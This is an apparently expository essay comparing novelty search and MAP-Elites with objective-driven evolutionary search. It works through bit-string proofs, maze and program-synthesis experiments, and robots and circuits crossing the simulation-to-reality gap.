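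Suppose the best string is 0101010101, and every other string scores the number of positions in which it differs from that one. This is the same Trap function with zeros and ones swapped in five places. The best string now belongs in the cell for five ones, along with 251 others, of which 1010101010 scores highest because it differs from the best string in every position. Once every cell holds its highest-scoring string other than the best one, the elites nearest the goal are all zeros and all ones, each five flips away. Reaching the goal from there takes about 830,000 evaluations on average, which is still far fewer than ten billion but about 800 times as many as guessing takes.

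Coarser cells also make the map slower to fill. Bossek and Sudholt show that if each cell groups strings with k different numbers of ones, the time to fill the map grows exponentially with k, even when the score is the number of ones. Under that score, the elite in each cell is the string with the most ones, and it has to lose k of them at once to reach the cell below.

However, novelty can solve Trap without a hand-made descriptor. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020) studies an algorithm that counts how often each score has occurred, compares the parent with its copy, and keeps whichever has the rarer score, regardless of whether that score is high or low. Trap gives each number of ones its own score, as a plain count of ones does, so the algorithm behaves the same way on both functions. In 3,333 runs on Trap, its running times were almost identical to those on the plain count. *Frequency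 Fitness Assignment* (2021), a second paper under the same main title, makes the same point about several related algorithms. The rearranged Trap should be no harder for them, because its score still counts differences from the best string.

Lehman and Stanley similarly used a maze robot's distance from the goal as its descriptor, and the search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. This approach works much better on Trap because, apart from the best string itself, all strings with the same score are the same number of flips from the goal. Robots at the same distance from the exit can still have routes of different lengths to reach it.

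### How wide a gap makes the map worthwhile

The map is slower than the (1+1) algorithm when nothing blocks the path to the goal. If the score is just the number of ones and the goal is all ones, the (1+1) algorithm needs at most about 76 evaluations for ten bits. The bound for the map is again 830, 11 times as many, because it may pick the leading string in only one try out of 11. Bossek and Sudholt prove that their algorithm needs on the order of this many evaluations, so the bound isn't just pessimistic.

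The map can be faster than the (1+1) algorithm on a family of functions called Jump. A string's score rises with its number of ones until it is w ones short of the goal, which is the string of all ones. Strings in the gap between that point and the goal score much lower, and the goal scores highest. The (1+1) algorithm gets stuck at the edge of the gap until it flips the last w zeros together, which takes time of order nʷ. The map still needs only n² log n, because it stores the low-scoring strings from the gap in empty cells.

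With 100 bits and a gap of two, the (1+1) algorithm takes about 27,000 evaluations to cross the gap from its edge, while the guarantee for the map is about 142,000. With a gap of three, the crossing takes about 2.7 million evaluations, and the guarantee for the map stays the same. So a local optimum alone doesn't justify using the map, even with the ideal descriptor. Escaping it must also require more simultaneous changes than ordinary mutation can produce in reasonable time.

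### Building a solution piece by piece

Trap and Jump are artificial problems. In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) asked the same question about two standard problems with many practical uses. They compared MAP-Elites with the (μ+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of μ solutions and replaces the worst whenever a new one is better. They used the same mutation for both and set μ to the number of cells in the map, so the algorithms differed only in which solutions compete with each other.

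Their first problem includes maximum coverage, in which the goal is to cover as many elements as possible with at most k sets. In a small railway version of their difficult case, direct lines connect each of 11 northern stations to each of 19 southern ones, making 209 lines. There are 11 inspectors, and an inspector at a station covers all its lines. Placing all the inspectors in the north covers all 209 lines, while placing them all in the south covers 121.

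The southern arrangement is a local optimum. Moving one or two inspectors north reduces the coverage to 119, because they cover some of the same lines as the inspectors who stayed behind. Moving three brings it back to 121, and moving four raises it to 125. A program that accepts only improvements therefore has to move four inspectors in a single step, which means flipping eight bits of particular kinds at once.

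MAP-Elites can avoid this problem if its descriptor is the number of inspectors. A single inspector covers 19 lines in the north and only 11 in the south, so the elite in the cell for one inspector is in the north. The best arrangements of two to 11 inspectors are also in the north. An arrangement with two inspectors scores worse than one with 11, but MAP-Elites never compares them because they are in different cells.

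The general proof works the same way. MAP-Elites first reaches the empty solution, in time of order n² log n. From any solution with fewer than k sets, adding some single set closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage. MAP-Elites adds such a set within about e·n·(n+1) evaluations on average, and after k additions the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of its original size. It therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best coverage, about 63%, in time of order n²(log n + k). Qian and colleagues note that this is the best ratio achievable in polynomial time. They also prove that on the bipartite example the (μ+1) algorithm needs exponential expected time to reach much more than half the best coverage.

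The result is correct, but it is weaker evidence for diversity than it sounds. The proof shows that MAP-Elites imitates the greedy algorithm, which adds whichever set improves coverage most and repeats until it has k. The greedy algorithm pursues the objective at every step and keeps only one solution. It has the same 63% guarantee, and in the railway example it would find the best arrangement after scoring 275 candidates, while the bound for MAP-Elites is about 38,000 evaluations. So pursuing the goal works well here if the search starts from nothing and builds up. MAP-Elites arrives at that strategy without being programmed to use it, which is useful when nobody knows the right order of construction. In this case, the designer who chose the descriptor presumably knew the order.

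The exponential average time for the other algorithm also comes from a very rare event. In the proof, a run starts with one locally optimal solution and no others within the budget, then copies that solution until it fills the population. This is exponentially unlikely, but escaping would take so long that these rare runs still make the average time exponential. With the proportions of the railway example, the lower bound in the proof is less than one evaluation until n passes about 200 million.

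Typical large runs would probably fail, but for a different reason. Random solutions include about half the available sets, the budget allows little more than a third, and every solution over the budget scores −1. With 300 sets, only about one run in a thousand would start with any solution inside the budget. In the other runs, the smallest solution would typically have about 125 sets, and a mutation would have to drop 15 at once to score better than −1. The problem is a flat score, not a local optimum, and a penalty that grew with the excess would probably fix it. MAP-Elites avoids this problem because it fills the cells for solutions with fewer sets regardless of their score.

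The second problem, set cover, is to choose sets that together include every element, with the lowest total weight. Qian and colleagues use the number of covered elements as the descriptor, and MAP-Elites again follows a greedy algorithm. Bossek and Sudholt prove a similar result for finding the network of lowest total weight that connects a set of points. Their map has a cell for each number of separate pieces, and their proof follows Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method that repeatedly adds the lowest-weight link between two separate pieces.

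### Sixty mazes that nobody designed as traps

Lehman and Stanley used hand-drawn mazes, so their results don't show how often novelty helps in ordinary mazes. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) tested this while introducing an alternative to novelty search.

Surprise search rewards robots for ending up far from where the program predicted. The program sorts the end points of each generation into clusters, tracks how each cluster's centre moved over the last two generations, and predicts that it will move the same way again. If the centre of a cluster on a straight track was at 3 and then at 5, the program predicts 7. A robot that stops at 7 scores 0, even if no robot has been there before. A robot that goes back to 3 scores 4, although novelty search would discourage that return.

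They first used four hand-drawn mazes, two of them from Lehman and Stanley, with 100 runs per method. In the medium maze, objective-driven search succeeded in 71 runs, compared with all 40 in the original experiment. The limit was now 75,000 evaluations instead of 250,000, which probably explains the difference. The three harder mazes gave these results:

| Maze | Objective function | Novelty | Surprise | Surprise without prediction |
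| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | far fewer than the others | 93 | 99 | 61 |
| Very hard | 0 | 85 | 99 | 88 |
| Extremely hard | 0 | 48 | 67 | 39 |

The last column is a control in which the program rewards distance from the current clusters and predicts nothing. Its results show that the prediction helps, but Gravina and colleagues say they lack evidence to explain why. The reviewers of an earlier paper suggested that surprise search may return to places it has already visited, with a different and possibly larger network each time. Its networks did grow larger, averaging 158 connections in the extremely hard maze, compared with 42 for novelty search. Surprise search was also tuned more, with about two dozen settings tried in each of these four mazes, compared with six for novelty search.

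They then generated 60 mazes by repeatedly dividing an empty square with walls, each with a gap in a random place. They fixed the settings in advance and ran every method 50 times in each maze. Novelty search succeeded more often than objective-driven search in 40% of the mazes, less often in 15%, and tied in the other 45%. Surprise search beat objective-driven search in 56% of the mazes and lost in 5%. It beat novelty search in 40% and lost in 8%.

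Averaged over all 60 mazes, search with the objective function needed 84,398 evaluations, novelty search 76,225 (about 10% fewer) and surprise search 71,865. In the hard hand-drawn maze, novelty search had needed 28,493 evaluations against 73,643 for the objective function, more than 60% fewer. Novelty search needed fewer evaluations in both cases, but its large advantage seems to depend on someone having placed the dead ends where they mislead the objective function.

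Even the 10% can't be generalized to all mazes, because Gravina and colleagues chose the number of walls so that the mazes would be neither easy for all three methods nor impossible. This excludes many mazes on which the methods would tie. A method also counts as winning a maze even if it leads by only one success in 50. Still, the generated mazes are a much fairer test than the hand-drawn ones, and novelty search did better on them.

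### Writing small programs

In *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search*, Jundt and Helmuth (2019) chose problems that lack the small, closed behaviour space of a maze. They evolved short programs to solve ten exercises of the kind set in introductory programming courses. Each exercise has at least 100 test cases, and a program's behaviour descriptor is the full list of its outputs.

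They compared four ways of choosing parents. One uses the total error over all the test cases, and another uses novelty alone. The third is lexicase selection, with each test case as a separate objective. The fourth adds a novelty score for every test case to the list that lexicase selection works through. A program's novelty on a test case is higher the fewer other programs give the same output. Each method had 100 runs on each exercise, with 1,000 programs per generation. The table gives the number of runs that produced a program which also passed a large set of unseen tests:

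| Exercise | Total error, 300 generations | Novelty, 300 | Lexicase, 300 | Lexicase with novelty, 300 | Lexicase, 1,000 | Lexicase with novelty, 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare String Lengths | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 39 |
| Double Letters | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 17 |
| Last Index of Zero | 4 | 1 | 29 | 35 | 30 | 51 |
| Mirror Image | 45 | 72 | 87 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| Negative to Zero | 6 | – | 62 | 61 | 60 | 83 |
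| Replace Space With Newline | 15 | 0 | 58 | 71 | 77 | 77 |
| Scrabble Score | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Syllables | 2 | 0 | 24 | 11 | 44 | 50 |
| Vector Average | 14 | 0 | 43 | 35 | 78 | 62 |
| X-Word Lines | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 47 | 65 |

Novelty search alone succeeded in 73 of 900 runs, 72 of them on a single exercise, Mirror Image. Selecting for low total error did slightly better, with 83 successes, and lexicase selection had 269. Novelty search produced very varied populations, but according to Jundt and Helmuth, there are too many ways to be novel without being good when a program has 100 outputs. Mirror Image asks a yes-or-no question about two lists of numbers. Limiting the outputs to yes and no isn't sufficient, though, since novelty search never solved Compare String Lengths, which also has yes-or-no outputs.

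They accept that a more carefully designed descriptor might have helped, but they had no obvious candidate. Supporters of novelty search had already acknowledged the general difficulty. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* says that the method "becomes lost in unrestricted domains" and proposes that people guide it there.

Adding novelty to lexicase selection made many more runs succeed, provided the search ran long enough. After 300 generations the two methods were practically tied, with 339 successes in 1,000 runs for the combination and 331 for lexicase alone. After 1,000 generations the totals were 562 and 464. The combination was significantly better on five exercises and significantly worse on one, Vector Average. Lexicase selection found few new solutions after about 500 generations, while the combination kept finding them until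 the end.

Some of this gain comes from better generalisation to unseen tests, although it looks like escape from local optima and Jundt and Helmuth interpret it that way. Lexicase selection often found programs that passed every training case and then failed the unseen tests, and the combination did this less often on five exercises. Jundt and Helmuth suggest that lexicase selection puts so much weight on individual cases that it favours programs that memorise a few awkward ones. A search that finds a program like this isn't stuck in a local optimum, because it has already reached the maximum training score.

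### Language models as the source of new candidates

In newer systems, a large language model performs the mutation. The program gives the model some earlier solutions, prompts it for a better one, scores the result and repeats. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) examines why some models do better than others in this role. Neither the average novelty of a model's solutions nor their novelty in the first generation predicted performance. Both coefficients were close to zero, although models that produced more novel solutions might be expected to search more widely and finish with better results.

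How often a model produced improvements strongly predicted its final score, and added information beyond how well the model did on its first attempt. The best runs tended to make frequent small improvements, whereas evolutionary searches often make a rare large one and then plateau for a long time. This finding needs some care, because a run that keeps improving its best score will tend to end with a good score almost by definition.

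The result on novelty concerns how much variety a model produces, while the case for novelty search concerns which solutions the program keeps. On Trap, the map and the (1+1) algorithm use the same mutation, so a given parent has equally varied offspring under both. The map does better because it keeps strings that the other algorithm throws away. Similarly, a search would gain little from a language model that produced very different programs if it kept only the top scorer. Correlations across models can't show whether an archive helps. Testing that requires comparing searches with and without the archive, using the same model and budget.

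Gaps may also matter less when a language model proposes the changes. Random mutation needs time of order nʷ to make w particular changes together, so a gap of three is already serious at 100 bits. A model that understands a program can rewrite a whole function in one step, making dozens of changes that only work together. Some local optima that would trap a random search for millions of evaluations may not trap such a model at all. Rewarding novelty would then help less on those problems, though it could still matter where the model keeps proposing variations on the same idea.

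### Conditions for a win

The calculations on bit strings suggest a rough rule for the other experiments. Keeping many behaviours divides the search effort among them, so the search slows as their number grows. The method is still faster overall if an objective-driven search would have lost even more time stuck at a local optimum. This requires a descriptor that treats the low-scoring stepping stones as distinct behaviours, and ordinary variation must be able to get from each one to the next.

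The hard maze meets all these conditions. In most of the programming exercises, searching for novelty alone takes too much computation because there are far too many possible output lists to explore. Adding novelty to lexicase selection keeps the computation manageable because the errors still direct much of the search. But the benefit appears only after several hundred generations, so someone who could run only 300 would have had little reason to include novelty.

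The rule is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows how wide the gaps are in a new problem or whether a descriptor separates the right solutions. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the descriptor, because splitting a population into any groups, even arbitrary ones, protects some weaker solutions from stronger ones.

An experiment could separate the two. It would run four searches with the same source of variation and the same number of evaluations. The first would keep the best scorers, and the second would also restart or make larger changes when it got stuck. The third would use a map with a sensible descriptor, and the fourth a map of the same size that assigns solutions to cells at random. If protection alone were responsible, the random map would do as well as the sensible one. On Trap the random map should fail, because strings with few ones would share cells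 with strings that have many and lose to them. Nobody can predict the result this way for programs or robot controllers.

The problems should come from a generator or an existing collection, without favoring cases where one method is known to struggle, and each search should get the same amount of tuning. Each should also run at several budgets, since the programming results changed so much between 300 and 1,000 generations. Distinguishing reliably between success rates of 50% and 60% would take about 400 runs per method, eight times as many as Gravina and colleagues ran in each generated maze. That many runs would take little compute for bit strings and simulated mazes, but could be very expensive if a language model proposed every candidate, so it would be sensible to start with small problems that need little compute per run.

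## The case for taking many different solutions to reality

A solution that works in a simulator may still fail on a real machine. The usual practice of taking only the highest scorer to the machine selects for quality, but also for solutions that benefit from the simulator's errors.

### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a simulator scores 1,000 gaits that would all do equally well on the real robot, and it makes an independent, normally distributed error on each. The gait with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favour, which averages about 3.2 standard deviations. If every gait covers one metre in reality and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the winner will cover about 1.32 metres in simulation but only one metre on the real robot. This happens even if no gait exploits a bug in the simulator. The expected error grows with the number of candidates,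 from 1.5 standard deviations for ten to 4.9 for a million, so a longer search overestimates the winner's performance by more.

Real candidates differ in quality, so the top scorer is usually partly good and partly lucky. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, quality and luck contribute equally to its lead. The best-scoring gait out of 1,000 then looks 4.6 standard deviations better than average but is really 2.3 better. It is still the best choice for someone who can try only one gait on the robot, so overrating alone is not enough reason to take several.

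Testing several solutions on the robot makes it possible to find out which works best there. In the same example, someone who tried the ten highest scorers on the robot and kept the best could expect a gait about 3.0 standard deviations above average instead of 2.3. This works only if the ten errors are independent. The top scorers in an ordinary evolutionary search are often close relatives, so an error that inflates one score probably inflates the others too, and the ten trials would give similar results. Choosing solutions that work in different ways is meant to make their errors more independent.

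Assuming normally distributed errors also understates how wrong a simulator can be, because a simulated robot that "explodes" can score far higher than any sound gait and still be useless in reality.

### Laboratories have quirks too

Testing on real hardware from the start avoids the simulator's errors, but a laboratory also has peculiarities that a search can exploit. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved circuits directly on a chip whose connections a computer can rewrite. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any outside components. Thompson used a population of 50 and a 100-cell corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to configure. Each circuit's score came from a five-second run on the chip. The experiment took two to three weeks, and after about 4,100 generations the best circuit appeared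 to work perfectly.

Only 32 of the circuit's 100 cells contributed to its behaviour. A few of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. He suspected that they acted on their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked over the range of about ten degrees that the population had experienced during evolution, but began to make small mistakes when he heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

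Thompson then loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the old corner lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the population again contained a perfect circuit. When he moved this new population back to the original corner, the best circuit again got worse and another one worked perfectly.

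The winning circuit was faulty after the move, but someone who had saved all 50 circuits could have found a nearly perfect replacement in about four minutes of testing. The population wasn't even very diverse, since its members had become genetically similar before their scores began to rise. But the change was also small, because both corners were on one chip and had nominally identical cells. This single experiment is encouraging evidence for keeping more than one solution.

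In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a stranger case. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal. The circuits consisted of ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. A random network of transistors is very unlikely to oscillate, so he also rewarded strong output, even if it was noise, to give the search somewhere to start. Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators.

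Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using the tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial. The test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

Other circuits depended on different equipment in the room. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors in one typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%.

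Supporters of diverse solutions would hope for this variety. Unplugging the soldering iron stopped some circuits but presumably did not affect those that picked up radio signals from the computers.

### A robot mapped twice

In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) used a simple four-legged robot with eight motors. Its gait depended on just two parameters, so the simulator could be compared with reality across the whole range of possible gaits. A gait's score was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

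Mouret and colleagues first evolved gaits in simulation and tried the best one on the robot. Over ten runs, the best gaits averaged 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm in reality. They blame most of the difference on slipping feet, which the simulator models poorly, and on unstable gaits, in which small inaccuracies have large effects.

They then ran 5,500 trials in simulation and another 5,500 on the real robot, more than 15 hours of walking, and mapped the scores for each. The simulated map has four main peaks. The real one is noisier and seems to have only one important peak. In one corner of the map, gaits do very well in simulation and very badly in reality, so a search that ends there finds a gait that is useless on the robot. But many other gaits cover more than 900 mm in both, which is about as good as hand-tuned gaits. Most of the simulator's errors are therefore concentrated in certain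 kinds of gait.

If a search had returned the best gait from each of the four simulated peaks, testing them all would have taken 40 seconds of walking, and one would have come from the peak that also exists in reality. That gait might still have failed, because the gaits that are good in both simulation and reality cover only a small part of that peak, and the simulated summit could lie outside it. Taking several well-separated gaits from each peak would have been safer. Nobody ran this search, so the maps show only that a varied set would have had a good chance of containing a gait that worked.

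The original ten runs suggest a simpler way to get variety, which is to restart an ordinary search ten times and try all ten winners on the robot. The winners' real distances had a standard deviation of 425 mm, which is larger than the mean. If no gait moved the robot backwards, at least one winner must have covered more than 800 mm, making it almost as good as the hand-tuned gaits. Diversity algorithms have to do better than this to be worth the extra effort.

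Mouret and colleagues also used the real trials to refine a single gait. They took the best gait from simulation and adjusted its parameters in ten steps on the robot. The gait improved significantly but still fell well short of the best real gait, which covers about 1,500 mm. Small adjustments are unlikely to help much if the starting gait is on a peak that does not exist in reality.

### The probability that one works

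The advantage of a varied set is easy to calculate if its members fail independently. If each has a chance p of working in reality, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one works with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If five different solutions each have an independent 0.2 chance of working in reality, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. Five copies of one solution would all work or all fail, so the chance would still be 0.2.

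The calculation changes a lot if the solutions can share a flaw because they all depend on the same faulty simulator or test. Suppose such a flaw makes them all fail half the time, and otherwise each works independently with a chance of 0.4. Each solution still has a 0.2 chance overall, but the chance that at least one of five works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 0.46.

| Solutions tried | Independent failures | Shared flaw half the time | Identical copies |
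| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With a shared flaw, the first few solutions help almost as much as they would if failures were independent. After that, adding more is nearly useless, because the chance that at least one works can never exceed 0.5. This doesn't require strong dependence between solutions. In this example, the correlation between the success of any two is only 0.25, which might easily look like near-independence in a small experiment.

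Choosing varied solutions usually means accepting some that look worse in simulation than the best one. The formula suggests that this can still be worthwhile. Five solutions that each have an independent 0.05 chance of working give a 0.23 chance of at least one success, slightly better than a single favourite with a 0.2 chance.

All these figures assume that someone tries the solutions in reality and can recognise the one that works. Without those trials, the user has to pick blindly, and the chance of success is 0.2 however varied the set is. A repertoire is therefore of little use for a spacecraft that gets one attempt at landing, but much more useful for a robot that can test a gait for a few seconds, fall over and try another. If failures are independent and the robot in the example gets up to five attempts, it would need 3.4 trials on average.

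### Intelligent Trial and Error

A robot can test all of five solutions, but a MAP-Elites map can contain thousands, so the robot needs a way to choose which ones to try. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) presents such a method, called Intelligent Trial and Error. It combines a map made in simulation with a procedure that uses each real trial to correct the map's predictions.

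Their main robot had six legs and 18 motors. Its controllers had 36 parameters with 21 possible values each, which allowed about 4 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. The descriptor was the proportion of time that each leg spent on the ground. With five intervals per leg, the map had 15,625 cells, and MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 of them. Making one map took 40 million simulated trials and two weeks on a 16-core computer. The simulated robot was undamaged and walked on flat ground.

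Each gait in the map comes with its simulated speed, which serves as the initial prediction of its real speed. The robot begins with the gait that has the highest prediction. After each trial, a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates unknown values from measurements of similar cases, updates the predictions for the whole map:

μ(x) = s(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(y − s_tested).

Here s(x) is the simulated speed of gait x, y lists the measured speeds of the gaits tried so far, and s_tested lists their simulated speeds. The vector k holds the similarity between x and each gait already tried. The matrix K holds the similarities of those gaits to one another, with a small allowance for measurement noise. It keeps two trials of nearly identical gaits from counting twice.

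The model therefore predicts the simulator's *error* and leaves the rest to the simulation. After a single trial, the formula is almost exactly

new prediction = simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed − simulated speed).

Cully and colleagues calculate the similarity between two gaits from their distance d in behaviour space, using the function (1 + a + a²/3)e⁻ᵃ, where a = √5·d/0.4. The similarity is 1 for identical behaviour and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

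Suppose that a map contains four gaits and that the robot has lost a leg. Gait A has the highest simulated speed, 0.40 metres per second, so the robot tries it first. It manages only 0.10, which is 0.30 less than predicted. The other predictions change as follows:

| Gait | Simulated speed (m/s) | Distance from A | Similarity to A | Prediction after the trial (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
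| A | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| D | 0.32 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Gait B looked almost as good as gait A in simulation, but it uses the legs in nearly the same way, so A's failure sharply lowers B's predicted speed. Gait D uses the legs very differently and keeps most of its predicted speed, so the robot tries D next.

The robot picks the gait with the highest value of μ(x) + 0.05σ(x), where μ(x) is the gait's predicted speed and σ(x) is the model's uncertainty about that prediction. The uncertainty starts at 1 for every gait, so it adds at most 0.05 metres per second to a gait's score. Cully and colleagues kept this bonus small because MAP-Elites had already done most of the exploration in simulation.

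The robot stops when the best speed it has measured is at least 90% of the highest prediction left in the map. After A's trial, the best measured speed is 0.10 and the highest prediction is 0.30, so it continues. If D then reaches 0.28, the robot stops and keeps D, because no gait in this small map has a prediction above about 0.31. Cully and colleagues also set a limit of 20 trials, which the robot reached in only 2 of 240 experiments.

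### Results on the six-legged robot

They tested the physical robot in six conditions, with 40 experiments in each (five for each of eight separately made maps). For comparison, they used a standard hand-designed gait in which the robot always has three legs on the ground. The table gives median speeds for the gaits that the robot found:

| Condition | Speed after adaptation (m/s) | Hand-designed gait (m/s) |
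| --- | --- | --- |
| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| One leg without power | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.30 | 0.12 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot needed a median of eight trials, or a little over a minute, to find a gait. With one leg shortened, it ended up walking as fast as it had with the hand-designed gait before the damage.

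The comparison with the hand-designed gait needs care because that gait stayed the same in every condition, while the robot could try up to 20 others from its map. Cully and colleagues say that the hand-designed gait's exact speed is not important and that it serves to show how ordinary gaits fail after damage. The results show that the map contained gaits that still worked, but not how much a different search method could have achieved on the same robot.

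The undamaged condition is the most direct test of transfer from simulation, because the ordinary reality gap is the only source of error. In a separate set of simulated runs, the best gait after 20 million trials had a median speed of 0.40 metres per second. The real robot reached a median of 0.32, about 20% less. It found its gait in a median of three trials, or 24 seconds, and needed at least two in nearly every experiment. The robot always tries the gait that was fastest in simulation first, so that gait alone almost never satisfied the stopping rule. It is harder to judge how much speed the extra trials gained, because the rule also makes the robot continue when other gaits merely look promising.

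Damage is in some ways an exaggerated reality gap, since the simulated robot has six working legs and the real one doesn't. But the error from a missing leg is unusually easy to avoid. A gait that barely uses the leg loses little when it is gone, and the descriptor separates gaits by how much they use each leg. When the robot lost its middle left leg, many of the gaits that still worked were among those that used this leg least. An error in simulated friction would be harder to avoid, because every walking gait depends on friction.

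### What the map contributed

Cully and colleagues replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. These tests took place in simulation, since they would have taken months on the robot and repeatedly worn it out. Each test removed one of the six legs and added noise to the measured speeds. The table gives median speeds in metres per second:

| Method | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
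| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Map, with gaits chosen at random | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Map and statistical model, without simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Map, with local search | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| No map, statistical model over all 36 parameters | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| No map, local search over all 36 parameters | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Most of the benefit comes from the map. The best of 17 gaits picked from it at random reached about 80% of the full method's speed, while methods without a map found no working gait in 17 trials. Random choice did well because every gait in the map was already the best of thousands of similar ones. The statistical model helped only when it started from the simulated speeds. Without them, it did slightly worse than random choice, because 17 trials are far too few to learn how speed varies across six dimensions.

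The table also shows that the full method was still improving after 17 trials, gaining about 0.05 metres per second by trial 150. A robot that stops after eight trials has probably found a good gait for the damage, but not the best one in its map.

These results are strong evidence that a simulated map helps a damaged robot, but weaker evidence that the map's variety is what helps, because the methods without a map also lack everything learned about walking from 40 million simulated trials. A fairer comparison would let the robot choose among thousands of fast gaits from ordinary simulated searches, perhaps with many restarts. If most of those gaits relied on the missing leg in the same way, the varied map should do much better. If the restarts produced enough variety by chance, as the ten runs with the four-legged robot seem to have done, the map's advantage could be small.

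The tests also used the same simulator for the map and for the damaged robot. The missing leg was therefore the only large error, so the tests do not measure how well a varied map works with bad friction or slow motors.

The objection that novelty search depends on a well-chosen descriptor has less force here. Cully and colleagues tried 11 other descriptors in simulation, including the robot's tilt, its energy use and how far it strayed from a straight line. After 17 trials, the ten they chose deliberately gave median speeds within 17% of that for ground contact. For the eleventh, they drew six numbers at random from a list of 63 for each map, and the median speed was only about 4% lower.

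That list is not completely neutral, since 48 of its 63 numbers describe individual legs, which suits an experiment that removes legs. The descriptor for straying from a line contains no information about individual legs, yet it did as well as ground contact. On the physical robot, maps based on tilt gave qualitatively similar results in the two conditions where Cully and colleagues tried them. Gaits that differ in one respect probably differ in others too, so the descriptor doesn't have to match the damage. But with the random descriptor, the slowest 5% of runs reached at most 0.14 metres per second, compared with 0.19 for ground contact, so a well-chosen descriptor may mainly help to avoid bad outcomes.

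Cully and colleagues also tested, again in simulation, whether a map made on flat ground was useful on slopes. With one leg missing, the robot still found gaits faster than 0.2 metres per second on slopes of up to ten degrees in either direction, in fewer than 15 trials. On steeper slopes it was slower and needed more trials. They attribute this to the simple controller, which cannot keep the legs vertical on a slope and so lets the feet slip. If they are right, every gait in the map has this limitation, and adding more gaits of the same kind would not remove it.

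### When nothing in the map works

Experiments with a second physical robot, an arm with eight joints, show more clearly what happens when the map lacks a suitable solution. The arm had to drop a ball into a bin, and the descriptor was the final position of its gripper. Cully and colleagues tested 15 maps, each with more than 11,000 ways of placing the gripper, under 14 kinds of damage, such as stuck joints and joints with a permanent offset of 45 degrees.

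In 12 of the 14 conditions, the arm came within five centimetres of the centre of the bin in every run, usually in fewer than 11 trials. In the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs. The map did not contain the positions that would have worked after the damage, because they were too different from the ones that worked before it. Cully and colleagues attribute this to the descriptor, which leads MAP-Elites to discard arm positions that reach the same place with the joints bent differently, and the damaged arm might have needed one of those.

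The researchers also ran the statistical model on the real arm without a map, searching directly over the joint angles. The arm reached the bin significantly less often than it did with a map in every condition. Unlike the tests with the six-legged robot, this comparison used real hardware throughout, but the method without a map again had no knowledge from simulation to start from.

The correction procedure is less suitable when the simulator is wrong about every gait. It assumes that similar gaits have similar errors and that very different gaits have almost unrelated ones. In the worked example, A's failure lowered B's prediction by 0.23 and D's by only 0.02. This assumption suits a missing leg, because many gaits are unaffected by the damage, but not a slippery floor that halves the speed of every gait.

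On such a floor, a gait with a simulated speed of 0.40 metres per second would reach 0.20. Under the stopping rule, the robot would then continue until no prediction in the map was above about 0.22, roughly the average simulated speed of the whole map. It would test one region after another, find the gaits slower than predicted, and probably use all 20 trials, although the first gait was already the best. If each correction spread more widely, the robot would detect the problem sooner. However, Cully and colleagues found in simulation that wider corrections slightly reduced the final speed, and they warn that the robot could miss promising gaits.

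## The case for making each solution robust instead

If every gait in a repertoire needs more grip than the real floor provides, trying them one after another wastes time. Another approach is to vary the grip of the simulated floor during training, so that no gait can depend on one value. A single gait that copes with all those floors may then be enough. Jakobi (1997) worked out this idea in detail in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, eleven years before the first paper on novelty search.

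### What a controller may rely on

Every simulator leaves out most of the world and models the rest slightly inaccurately. Jakobi therefore asks the designer to choose a "base set", the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task needs. The simulator models these at least roughly. It also contains "implementation aspects", which have no basis in reality but need some value for the program to run. For example, a sensor pointing at a spot the designer never modelled still has to return a number.

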